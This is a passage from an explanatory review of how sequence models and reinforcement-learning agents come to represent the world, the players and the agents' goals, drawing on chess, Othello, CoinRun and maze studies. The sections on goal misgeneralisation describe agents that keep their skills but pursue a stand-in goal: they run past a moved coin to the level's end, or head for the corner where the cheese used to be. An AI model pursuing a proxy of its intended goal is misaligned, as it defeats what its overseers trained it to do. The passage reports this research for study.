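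Even after 60 random moves, the model trained on human games isn't clearly worse than the one trained on random games. It fails in 49.5% of games, compared with 67.3% for the largest random-trained model. However, the random-trained model played under conditions about as familiar to it as possible, starting after ten moves from its own training set and facing a random opponent. Balogh and Jelasity tested the unfamiliar openings only on models trained on Lichess games, so their study doesn't show which model would do better from the same starting positions.

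Familiar positions can't fully explain the low failure rate of 10.7%. An opponent's random moves soon lead to positions that two competent players wouldn't produce, yet the model still replies legally in most games. The Lichess data may have prepared it for this, because players of all strengths use the site and their games include many bad moves and the replies to them. Tracking who is playing, for example by estimating the players' skill, also helps a model predict moves in such data. The 16 million online games are very different from the 112,000 championship games in both respects.

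### Scoring every legal move

Expert games lack many of the legal moves in each position and many of the possible positions that random games include. One of the other training objectives in the chess study supplies the missing moves but not the missing positions. It scores the model's whole prediction against a uniform distribution over what the rules allow, rather than against the one move that was played. For the first token of a move, the target gives equal probability to every square with a piece that can move. For the second, it gives equal probability to every square that the chosen piece can reach. The target therefore doesn't depend on how good a legal move is, and illegal moves get 0.

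If ambiguity about legal moves is an obstacle, this objective should help models trained on competent play and make little difference to models trained on random play. Results on ordinary test games matched this prediction when the training datasets were large. The share of illegal moves fell from 0.15% to 0.02% for models trained on human games and from 0.23% to 0.09% for those trained on Stockfish games. For models trained on ten million random games, it stayed almost the same, at 0.14% and 0.15%. With only 500,000 high-quality games, the share fell slightly, from 3.60% to 3.29%.

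Against a random opponent, however, the Lichess model trained this way failed in 91.4% of games, up from 10.7%. Much of the increase comes from longer games rather than illegal moves. The model no longer tends to play good moves, so it doesn't win quickly, and its games last 132 moves on average instead of 50. Many therefore get close to the 150-move limit. Illegal moves caused failure in 15.1% of games, or about 1.1 per 1,000 moves, nearly the same rate as before.

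The new objective also provides some of the best evidence for the authors' idea about familiar ground. In another test, white always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model is in effect playing against itself. The Lichess model failed through an illegal move in 3.0% of these games with the ordinary objective and in 34.1% with the new one, even though it had learned the legal moves in human positions better with the new one. The games were also longer with the new objective, but the failure rate per 1,000 moves still rose, from about 0.4 to 2.8. For the largest model trained on random games, that rate hardly changed, from 1.28 to 1.32.

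A model that plays any legal move soon reaches positions that people don't, and the Lichess data doesn't show which moves are legal there. The model trained on random games doesn't have this problem, because arbitrary moves lead to the kind of position it was trained on. Labelling every legal move therefore keeps a model from confusing bad moves with illegal ones, but only in positions that the recorded players reached.

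### Does the board that a probe reads decide the move?

In chess, models trained on expert games score higher on the usual probing measure than models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity fitted linear probes to the last layer and measured their accuracy on squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one. With 500,000 games, accuracy was 74.7% for the expert-trained model and 60.1% for the random-trained one. With the largest human and random sets, it was 91.8% and 88.1%. In Othello, the random-trained models scored higher. However, each probe was tested on games like those its model had trained on, and chess pieces are easier to guess in human games because people tend to put them in the same places.

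Several results suggest that these models don't choose their moves from the board that the probe reads. One can calculate the direction in which changing the last-layer activations would most quickly reduce the probe's error, and the direction that would most quickly reduce the error in predicting the next move. If both depended on the same information, the two directions should overlap. In all 24 models they were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine between 0 and 0.034.

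An opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe made it less accurate but was also surprisingly ineffective at making the model fail. The largest random-trained model had a failure rate of 54.1% against this opponent, compared with 67.3% against a random one. The model's illegal moves in those games were usually also illegal on the probe's board, so the model made these mistakes even though the probe had recovered the relevant information. In a third experiment, Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe together with the model, which rewards the model for making the board readable. The probes became almost perfect on the large datasets, but the models were barely more reliable.

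The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space are almost always close to perpendicular. The probes also read only the last layer. By then, a network could already have used the board to compute its move and stopped using it, much as the object-counting model did in an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello model's representation of the board at every layer, and the predicted moves changed as expected. The chess results show convincingly that a readable board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal play, but the network may still have used the board in earlier layers.

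### Giving the model the board during training

*Chess-World-Model* trains networks to output the chess position instead of predicting moves. Walker and Lyons, who built the benchmark, train each network on ten million human games, with the correct position after every move as the target. The position includes the 64 squares, whose turn it is, the remaining castling rights and the move counters. An answer counts only if every part is correct. They then test the networks on unseen human games and unseen random games.

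Human games contain nearly everything a network needs to learn how the pieces move. The largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million parameters, gave the exact position 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on new human games and 96.60% to 99.03% of the time on random games of the same lengths. Errors were much more common on random games, but a network that had only memorised typical human positions would have done far worse. Every move in the random test also occurs somewhere in the training data, so new kinds of move don't explain the difference.

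Full-length random games were much harder. The best network gave the exact position only about 80% of the time. Another network, Gated DeltaNet, dropped from 98.71% accuracy on random games of human length to 61.19% on full-length ones. This is another reason to doubt comparisons in the other chess study that involve games of very different lengths.

None of these networks trained on random games, so the benchmark can't show whether random or expert games are better for training. It does suggest that a network can learn the position from competent play when the training objective requires it. The harder problem for a next-token model may be that predicting competent moves depends less on tracking every part of the position accurately.

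### Does a good player need the whole board?

In a comment on *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, Nanda's post about the linear board code, one reader argues that a perfect player would discard any detail of the board that never affects its choice of move. Chess endgame databases, for example, contain perfect moves for positions with few pieces but no concepts that a person would recognise. On this view, the championship model's poorer representation of the board could be a sign that it has learned which details matter for choosing a move.

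Others in the discussion reply that this describes a perfect player after unlimited training. Training of real networks stops well before that point, and two networks that play equally well could encode different amounts of information about the board. Looking up a move in an endgame database also requires the exact position, whereas Othello-GPT has to infer the position from a list of moves.

The argument fits the championship model badly. Li and colleagues trained it to predict champions' moves and didn't reward it for winning. Its gaps also include details that matter for winning, because it stops tracking which moves are legal as soon as someone plays an unusual one, and a player who makes an illegal move can't win. To find out how much of the board a winning player needs, one would have to train a network to win from move lists alone and then test which tiles affect its choices.

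## Mixed sources: representing who is acting

Estimating the players' skill helps a model predict the Lichess games because players of all strengths use the site. Estimating other hidden facts about the source of a trajectory helps for the same reason, such as an agent's current goal, the rules it follows or a writer's reliability.

### Two players in one dataset

Suppose players repeatedly choose between attacking and defending. Anna attacks 90% of the time and Ben 10%. A dataset contains the same number of games from each player but omits their names. A model that ignores the earlier choices in a game predicts an attack with 50% probability, so its loss is 1 bit per choice. A model given the player's identity would have a loss of 0.469 bits. The predictive gain of the player's identity is therefore 0.531 bits per choice.

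The earlier choices supply most of this information. After one attack, the player is Anna with probability 0.9, so the next choice is an attack with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Earlier choices that the model uses | Average loss on the next choice (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 0.680 |
| Two | 0.589 |
| Many | close to 0.469 |

If Anna had played every game, the loss would be 0.469 bits from the first choice, and there would be nothing to infer. In general,

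*I*(*A*; *Z* | *F*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *F*)

so a variable that never varies in the data has no predictive gain. A single actor gives a model something to infer only if that actor's aim or mood changes.

Adding the players' names to the data would save a model that already uses the earlier choices at most 1 bit over a whole game, because a name that picks out one of two equally likely players carries only 1 bit. By comparison, inferring the player saves a model about half a bit on nearly every choice. Likewise, a label that names the source of a text can save a model that already uses the earlier text no more bits than the label carries.

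With a mixture of players, a model can also no longer merge all the move orders that reach the same chess position. An order that left a queen unprotected for a turn suggests that the players are weaker and will continue differently.

### Skill in a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for an estimate of player skill in two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, trained on 16 million Lichess games. The networks predict the move list one character at a time and are not given the players' Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength.

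A linear probe that predicted White's rating between turns 25 and 35 was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could get fairly close. Karvonen therefore trained a probe to tell players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained one. Skill was easiest to read in the last layer, and the board in earlier layers. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board and some candidate moves, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects.

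To test whether the network uses the estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make it play like a weaker one. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300. In half the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves. The table gives the score in percent, counting a draw as half a win.

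| Network and start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After a random start, adding skill raised the larger network's score by a factor of 2.6. The network probably treats the strange opening as a sign of weak players and continues with the moves such players would make. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The network could therefore play better than it did, but it did not predict good moves from those players. Adding skill could help less from a normal start, since the training games had an average rating of 1690, already above the network's own level.

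The large drops from subtracting skill are weaker evidence, because many edits could make a network play badly. Karvonen used only edits that left more than 98% of moves legal, which rules out general breakdown, but a comparison with edits of the same size in random directions would be more convincing. The name "skill" also only partly fits this variable, because the probe responds to moves that look weak even when no weak player made them, as in the random openings.

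The same networks also represent the board. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the 16-layer network's internal representation of the board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the edit. A network trained on human games can therefore learn both the state of the board and something about the player.

### Outplaying the players in the data

A model that imitates weak players can sometimes beat them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word for a model that earns more reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. In their theory, each of *k* experts is equally likely to have made any recorded choice, so the model with the lowest loss predicts the average of their behaviour:

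*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*)

If the model samples its moves from this average, it gets the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward. To beat the best expert, it has to sample at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely moves. Near temperature 0, it always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

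The vote helps when the players' errors vary. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves at random. Each bad move then has a probability of 15%, and the vote always selects the best move. If the players instead all make the same tempting blunder 60% of the time, the vote always selects the blunder and does worse than any of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single expert is enough if that expert errs at random, so a mixture of people is only one way to get varied errors.

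They tested this with 50-million-parameter networks, each trained on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Much of the benefit of a low temperature came from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

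Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety. The recorded moves in common positions did become less varied as the cap rose. But the same result would occur if networks of this size could not play much above a rating of 1500. Karvonen's 16-layer network is equally large and learned from better players, yet its results against Stockfish suggest a rating of only 1400 to 1450. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help separate the two explanations.

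The model doesn't need to know who is acting to benefit from a vote. Tracking skill could even limit the benefit, because once the model has recognised weak players, the vote is among similar players. The theory leaves out this effect by making every expert equally likely in every situation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes skill denoising, the removal of errors described here, from skill selection and skill generalisation, and links each to the diversity of the data.

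### Which rules are in force

Sources can also differ in the rules they follow. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of Othello variants, using 20 million random games of each with no label for the variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move that traps a line of discs flips only the two at the ends. NoMidFlip and standard Othello produce the same boards until a player traps three or more discs in a line. After that, the same sequence of moves can produce a different board under each set of rules.

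While a move list fits both games, the best prediction is a weighted average:

*P*(move) = *P*(Othello | list) · *P*(move | Othello) + *P*(NoMidFlip | list) · *P*(move | NoMidFlip)

The prediction for each game is uniform over its legal moves. A model needs both boards to make these predictions and the probability of each game to combine them.

The network encodes the two games' boards in nearly the same way. Editing one game's board with a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using the matching probe. The probability of each game is also readable from layer 5 onwards, with about 90% accuracy.

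Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to a few components in layers 4 and 5. They pushed these components towards one game or the other on move lists that fit both, and measured how the model divided its probability among moves that only one of the games allows. Ordinary Othello's share was 0.48 before the edit, 0.68 after a push towards Othello, and 0.01 after a push towards NoMidFlip. A similar edit to another attention head in layer 5 had no effect.

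Removing the components raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, to 0.0115. The total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, so average legality is again a poor measure of the effect.

The network sometimes treats a game as ordinary Othello even when the moves fit another game too. In a more distant variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Random DelFlank games soon include a move that Othello forbids. Of 20 million games, about 19,500 should fit both sets of rules after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. A model therefore loses almost nothing by assuming that longer lists of moves that fit both come from ordinary Othello. On such lists, Chawla and colleagues could read the Othello board from layer 5 with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only about 67%.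 Pushing layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77.4%, so the network had kept some ability to track that board but wasn't using it.

### An agent's current aim

Unlike the rules, an agent's aim can change within a trajectory. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of agents crossing a 7×7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. Each agent pursued three subgoals in a row, each of which was to visit two particular colours in order. The recordings contain observations and actions, but no subgoals or rewards.

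A linear probe identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onward. Guessing among the four subgoals would be right about 25% of the time. Perfect accuracy isn't possible because an agent's first steps towards a new subgoal could usually lead to several of them. As the agent moved, the probe assigned more probability to the correct subgoal.

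Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small controller for each subgoal, using labelled recordings. A controller changes the activations *e* at one layer to *e* + *Ue*, where *U* is a matrix learned for that subgoal. They tested the controllers on a sequence of six subgoals whose transitions never appeared in the training data. Switching the controllers on in the right order solved this longer task with a high success rate. Controllers worked best in the middle layers, although the subgoals were still readable near the end of the network.

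Because the controllers were trained with labels, it is unclear how much of the structure came from their own training. In another experiment, a controller trained without labels learned to switch at nearly the same moments as the agents' real subgoals changed, but only when the pretrained network stayed frozen. This suggests that imitation had already organised the network around the agents' aims. The resulting control was imperfect, since inserting the code for "go to blue" in a simulated four-legged robot raised its success rate only from 23% to 36%.

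### Known tasks and new tasks

A model can learn each player separately when the data contains only two, but with thousands it may do better to learn a quantity such as skill, which also applies to players it has never seen. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice in a problem where both strategies have exact formulas.

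Each training sequence has a hidden task, a vector *w* of eight numbers. The model sees pairs of inputs and outputs with *y* = *w* · *x* + noise and must predict the output for the next input. Training draws *w* from a fixed list of *M* vectors. A model that knows the list can weigh each vector by how well it fits the examples so far:

*ŵ* = Σ *pᵢ* *wᵢ*, with *pᵢ* proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (*yⱼ* − *wᵢ* · *xⱼ*)² / 2σ²)

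Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does badly on new ones. The alternative, ridge regression, estimates *w* directly:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* and *y* hold the inputs and outputs seen so far. It needs no list and is the best method for new vectors drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved as if they were choosing from the list, and with more they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the model closer to the list method below this threshold, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the list method had a lower training loss. Predictive gain alone therefore doesn't determine which variable a model learns.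 The threshold was higher for larger networks, perhaps because they can store a longer list, and lower with a stronger penalty on large weights.

The pattern also appears in other problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same two strategies in three settings, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition persists when the training tasks have more structure and doesn't depend on the test tasks.

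Newer work shows the length of training also matters. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and found two thresholds in *K*. Below the lower one, the network memorises the chains before it learns a general method. Between the two, it learns the general method first but later replaces it with memorised chains. Above the upper one, it appears to keep the general method indefinitely because it lacks the capacity to store so many chains reliably.

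*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simpler model mathematically and also predicts that, with enough tasks, the model first learns a general solution and later replaces it with a specialised one. The general phase lasts longer when there are more tasks. So a network that can handle unfamiliar sources halfway through training may later lose that ability.

One network can also use both strategies. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) shows that, on familiar tasks, the activations of small transformers are close to an average of one vector per known task, weighted by the tasks' probabilities. On new tasks, the networks use directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. These directions appear only when the training tasks are diverse enough. The results partly carry over to a language model trained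 on ordinary data. In a test with several possible personas, the weights in the model's average shifted with accumulating evidence much as probabilities should.

### Truth and truthful sources

Writers differ in reliability, so a language model can predict text better by inferring what kind of source wrote it. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models come to represent truth this way, without labels. In this account, truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model groups these sources into a truthful persona.

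Alpaca is a language model trained to follow instructions. When it was given questions that invite common misconceptions, a linear probe on its activations could predict from the question alone whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%, moderately above chance. The model had not yet started its answer, so the prediction must have been based on something else, such as the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

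After Alpaca was trained on truthful answers to some of the questions, human judges rated 58.0% of its answers to unrelated ones truthful, up from 31.7%. Training it on untruthful answers lowered the share to 6.7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. These results are consistent with the model having learned a general switch between kinds of source, but "no" is often the right answer in this dataset, so the model may have learned a shortcut instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

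A clearer test uses artificial arithmetic. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to be "true". Named agents then wrote equations. In one version of the data, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. In the other, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about others.

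The model then had to continue equations by an agent who had been truthful about three operators but had never used the fourth in training. When the training data included consistently truthful agents, the model predicted the fourth operator's true meaning. Without them, it predicted the false one, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator. Both versions of the data included the true meaning of every operator, so the model was generalising from the resemblance between agents. In the version with consistent agents, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever kind of agent was writing. The model seems to compute both answers and output the one that fits the source.

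*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses training sequences with no named agents or differences in style. Each sequence contains two unrelated claims, such as one about a city's country and one about a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both answers are random, so checking the first claim helps to predict the second. With many possible answers, the gain from knowing whether the sequence is truthful approaches the entropy of that variable, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are truthful and 0.081 bits when 99% are. The gain is 0 when all the sequences are truthful, as it was when Anna played every game.

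At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches and developed a linear code for truth after about 7,500. The code took longer to appear at ρ = 0.999 and did not appear at ρ = 1. The network compares its stored answer with the one it reads. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel, and a later rescaling step makes the network more confident in its stored answer to the next question. A simplified network with fixed attention developed the code even at ρ = 1, so the code doesn't always require a mixture of sources.

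The experiment shows that a truth direction doesn't need to rely on style. But it doesn't show whether the direction represents the truth of a statement or the reliability of its source, because the two always agree in these data. Sequences with one true and one false fact would separate them.

Tests on Llama 3 suggest that the "true" direction in its activations at least partly represents the source's reliability. Replacing two true sentences before an unrelated fact with two false ones made the correct completion about 4.6 times less likely, and shifting the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise its probability again. If the direction only recorded whether the last sentence was true, it shouldn't affect an unrelated fact, whereas an estimate of the writer's reliability should. Karvonen's chess networks similarly played worse after an opening that looked weak.

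It is less clear how much tracking reliability helps a model predict ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues point to news articles, where two events labelled "certainly false" occur together about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that, according to the article, didn't happen, which would include a strike accurately reported as called off. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether false claims cluster.

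Researchers could test what a direction tracks by giving the model false statements from usually reliable sources and true ones from unreliable sources. They would also need facts that most sources get wrong. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, "true" means the answer that the training data usually give, so a network like theirs would mark the correction of a popular error as false. Alpaca's improvement on common misconceptions is some evidence that a model can also represent sources that reject popular errors.

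Even that doesn't help if every source shares an error. The human-simulator problem then returns, with all the writers in place of the person who judges the footage. Joshi and colleagues accept that, under their hypothesis, a model can't extend truthfulness to subjects on which its training data contain no true statements.

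## Varied environments and varied goals in reinforcement learning

A model can't infer anything about the source of its data if that source never changes. Reinforcement learning agents have the same limit, but researchers can choose what varies in their training. They can change the environment at every attempt and keep the goal fixed, or do the reverse. Suppose a warehouse robot always fetches its parcel from the far wall, but the shelves are rearranged every day. It has to recognise shelves wherever they are, and never needs to recognise a parcel. If the shelves stay put and the robot has to fetch whatever someone asks for, it can memorise the route to each shelf, but it has to know what each shelf holds.

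### More levels, clearer features

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right-hand end. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play the game and looked for the objects that the network had learned to recognise. The network takes one small image at a time as input. It outputs probabilities for its next action and a value, which estimates its chance of reaching the coin.

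The researchers took the activations from the third of five convolutional layers, combined them into a few features, and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the network's value estimate. Some features responded to buzzsaws, others to enemies or coins. To check that the network used these features, the researchers edited its weights to stop it from detecting buzzsaws. It then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, and didn't fail more often because of other hazards. Making buzzsaws invisible in the game raised the buzzsaw failure rate to 32.2%, so the edit hadn't removed all of the network's information about them.

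Features like these were hard to find in a network trained on only 100 levels. That network seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. The researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to form at a particular level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. The argument for the "only if" part is stronger, since a network that can memorise its levels doesn't need general features. The researchers didn't expect the "if" part to hold strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

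They tested the idea using seven different numbers of training levels, with two networks trained for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% |
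| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

Success on new levels rises steadily with the number of training levels, much as sequence models switch from memorising tasks to using a general method when trained on more of them. The judgements of the features are far noisier. One researcher rated a 100-level network's features 52.5% interpretable, and the other rated them 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from the shape of the value curve, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear, which may have biased the result. They called the hypothesis highly unproven. With 3,000 training levels, the networks completed 90% of new levels, but the judges could make sense of only about a third of their features.

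The words "at that level" matter because CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the features the researchers could find were for objects. They also varied the game's appearance with random sprites and added noise, but this didn't help one of their methods, which generates images to show what a feature responds to. They think the game needs so little visual skill that simple shortcuts still work. Varying something seems to help only if the task depends on it.

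### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a hundred thousand different CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the end. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had just got stuck or died, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

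The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. But every training trajectory that reached the coin also reached the end, so a reward for reaching the end would have produced the same training signal. Reward alone therefore could not select the intended variable. The agent learned whichever variable was easier for that network and algorithm, and "keep going right" is apparently easier than "find the coin".

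Counting collected coins understates the failure, because an agent that runs to the end hits many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Yet in that training set, an agent that ignored the coin and still got about 55% of the moved ones would have lost less than 1% of the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then cope with coins anywhere in the level.

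Agents needed more varied training in mazes than in CoinRun. In one version, an agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions inside a region around the corner. The agents continued to rely on location until that region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent could still succeed in training by going to the top right and then looking for cheese nearby. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level conflicts more directly with a strategy of going right.

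Other experiments used different stand-ins. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training never separated colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that standard. In another maze, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

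Even within one agent, the same rewards produced two different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chooses actions, learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic, which estimates value and guides the actor's training, learned to value a particular location. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, the actor continued through it in all 114 trials, moving away from the positions the critic valued most.

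The 2020 network, which had a feature for coins, fails in the same way. It runs to the end of the level unless it happens to hit a moved coin on the way. On ordinary levels, coins appeared to raise the network's value estimate. When researchers applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coins generally had no such effect, and no single feature corresponded cleanly to them. The original coin feature may have partly represented a coin in its usual surroundings rather than the coin alone.

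### Inside the maze agent

An agent that ignores the cheese might not represent it at all, or might represent it but give it little weight. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese in the top right of the maze, and found parts of the network, called channels, that track where the cheese is. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This often steered the agent towards that other location.

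The steering worked less well for locations far from the path to the top right corner. When the inserted activations came from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The agent has an explicit representation of the cheese, since researchers can find it and change the route by editing it, but a tendency to go where the cheese was in training can override it. The two nearly always agreed in training, so the agent got little training on which to follow when they conflicted.

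An agent trained with fixed goals can still learn the intended variable. The maze agent did, but its training did not determine when that variable should control its behaviour. A probe on ordinary mazes would not have revealed this.

### Many goals in one world

Varying the goal requires an agent to learn different things. In the room with two exits, an agent that only ever has to get out can take the window every time and never learn how well the door works. If someone might ask it to leave by the door, or to choose between plans that depend on the door, not knowing this hurts its performance.

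Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a formal version of this observation. Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. Its rules are the transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

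The agent is any rule that takes a history and a stated goal and returns an action. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. The simplest goals require a particular state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals are sequences of these, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

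The agent also has to be competent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, it must satisfy

*P*(success with this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · *P*(success with the best possible agent)

With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. This is a regret bound because it limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance.

Suppose the door in the room sticks and opens with an unknown probability *p* on each push. An observer who can see only the agent's choices can measure *p* by offering a goal with two alternatives. Both require the agent to push the door ten times. In the first, the door must open at most *r* times, and in the second, more than *r* times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. Since the agent can't change how the door behaves, it can only pick the likelier one.

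If *p* is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. The observer raises *r* step by step, sees where the choice switches, and concludes that *p* lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the same method would narrow *p* to between 0.296 and 0.306. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities.

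An imperfect agent blurs the switching point. With δ = 0.4, for example, the agent may choose the wrong side when *r* is 2, because 38% is still more than 60% of the 62% it could have had. It can't do so when *r* is 3. The theorem bounds the resulting error:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here *P̂* is the observer's estimate of the true probability *P*. For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. For an agent that performs only a tenth as well as the best one, the same bound holds at *n* = 901, so even a poor agent must contain accurate information about *P* if it maintains that performance over long enough sequences.

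The bound is weak for rare events. With the same *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of up to 0.0047 for a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, nearly five times the transition's probability. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a generally competent agent that has learned nothing about a rare accident, such as the fall down the warehouse stairwell that never appears in the expert drivers' records.

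### Why short-sighted agents escape

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If the agent has to get through the door on its next move, and no other action could work, it should push the door whether *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. It only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. The size of *p* matters when goals compare long sequences.

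They also tested a weaker version of the competence condition by training agents on trajectories from a random policy in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every amount of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the first theorem guaranteed nothing. In this small environment, though, success on most goals was enough for the average error in the recovered probabilities to fall at about the theorem's worst-case rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

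Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves results of this kind for average performance, which is a more realistic condition. The argument treats each goal as a bet. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse side with probability ½ − *m*. If an agent picks the worse side a fraction *w* of the time, it falls short of the best success rate by

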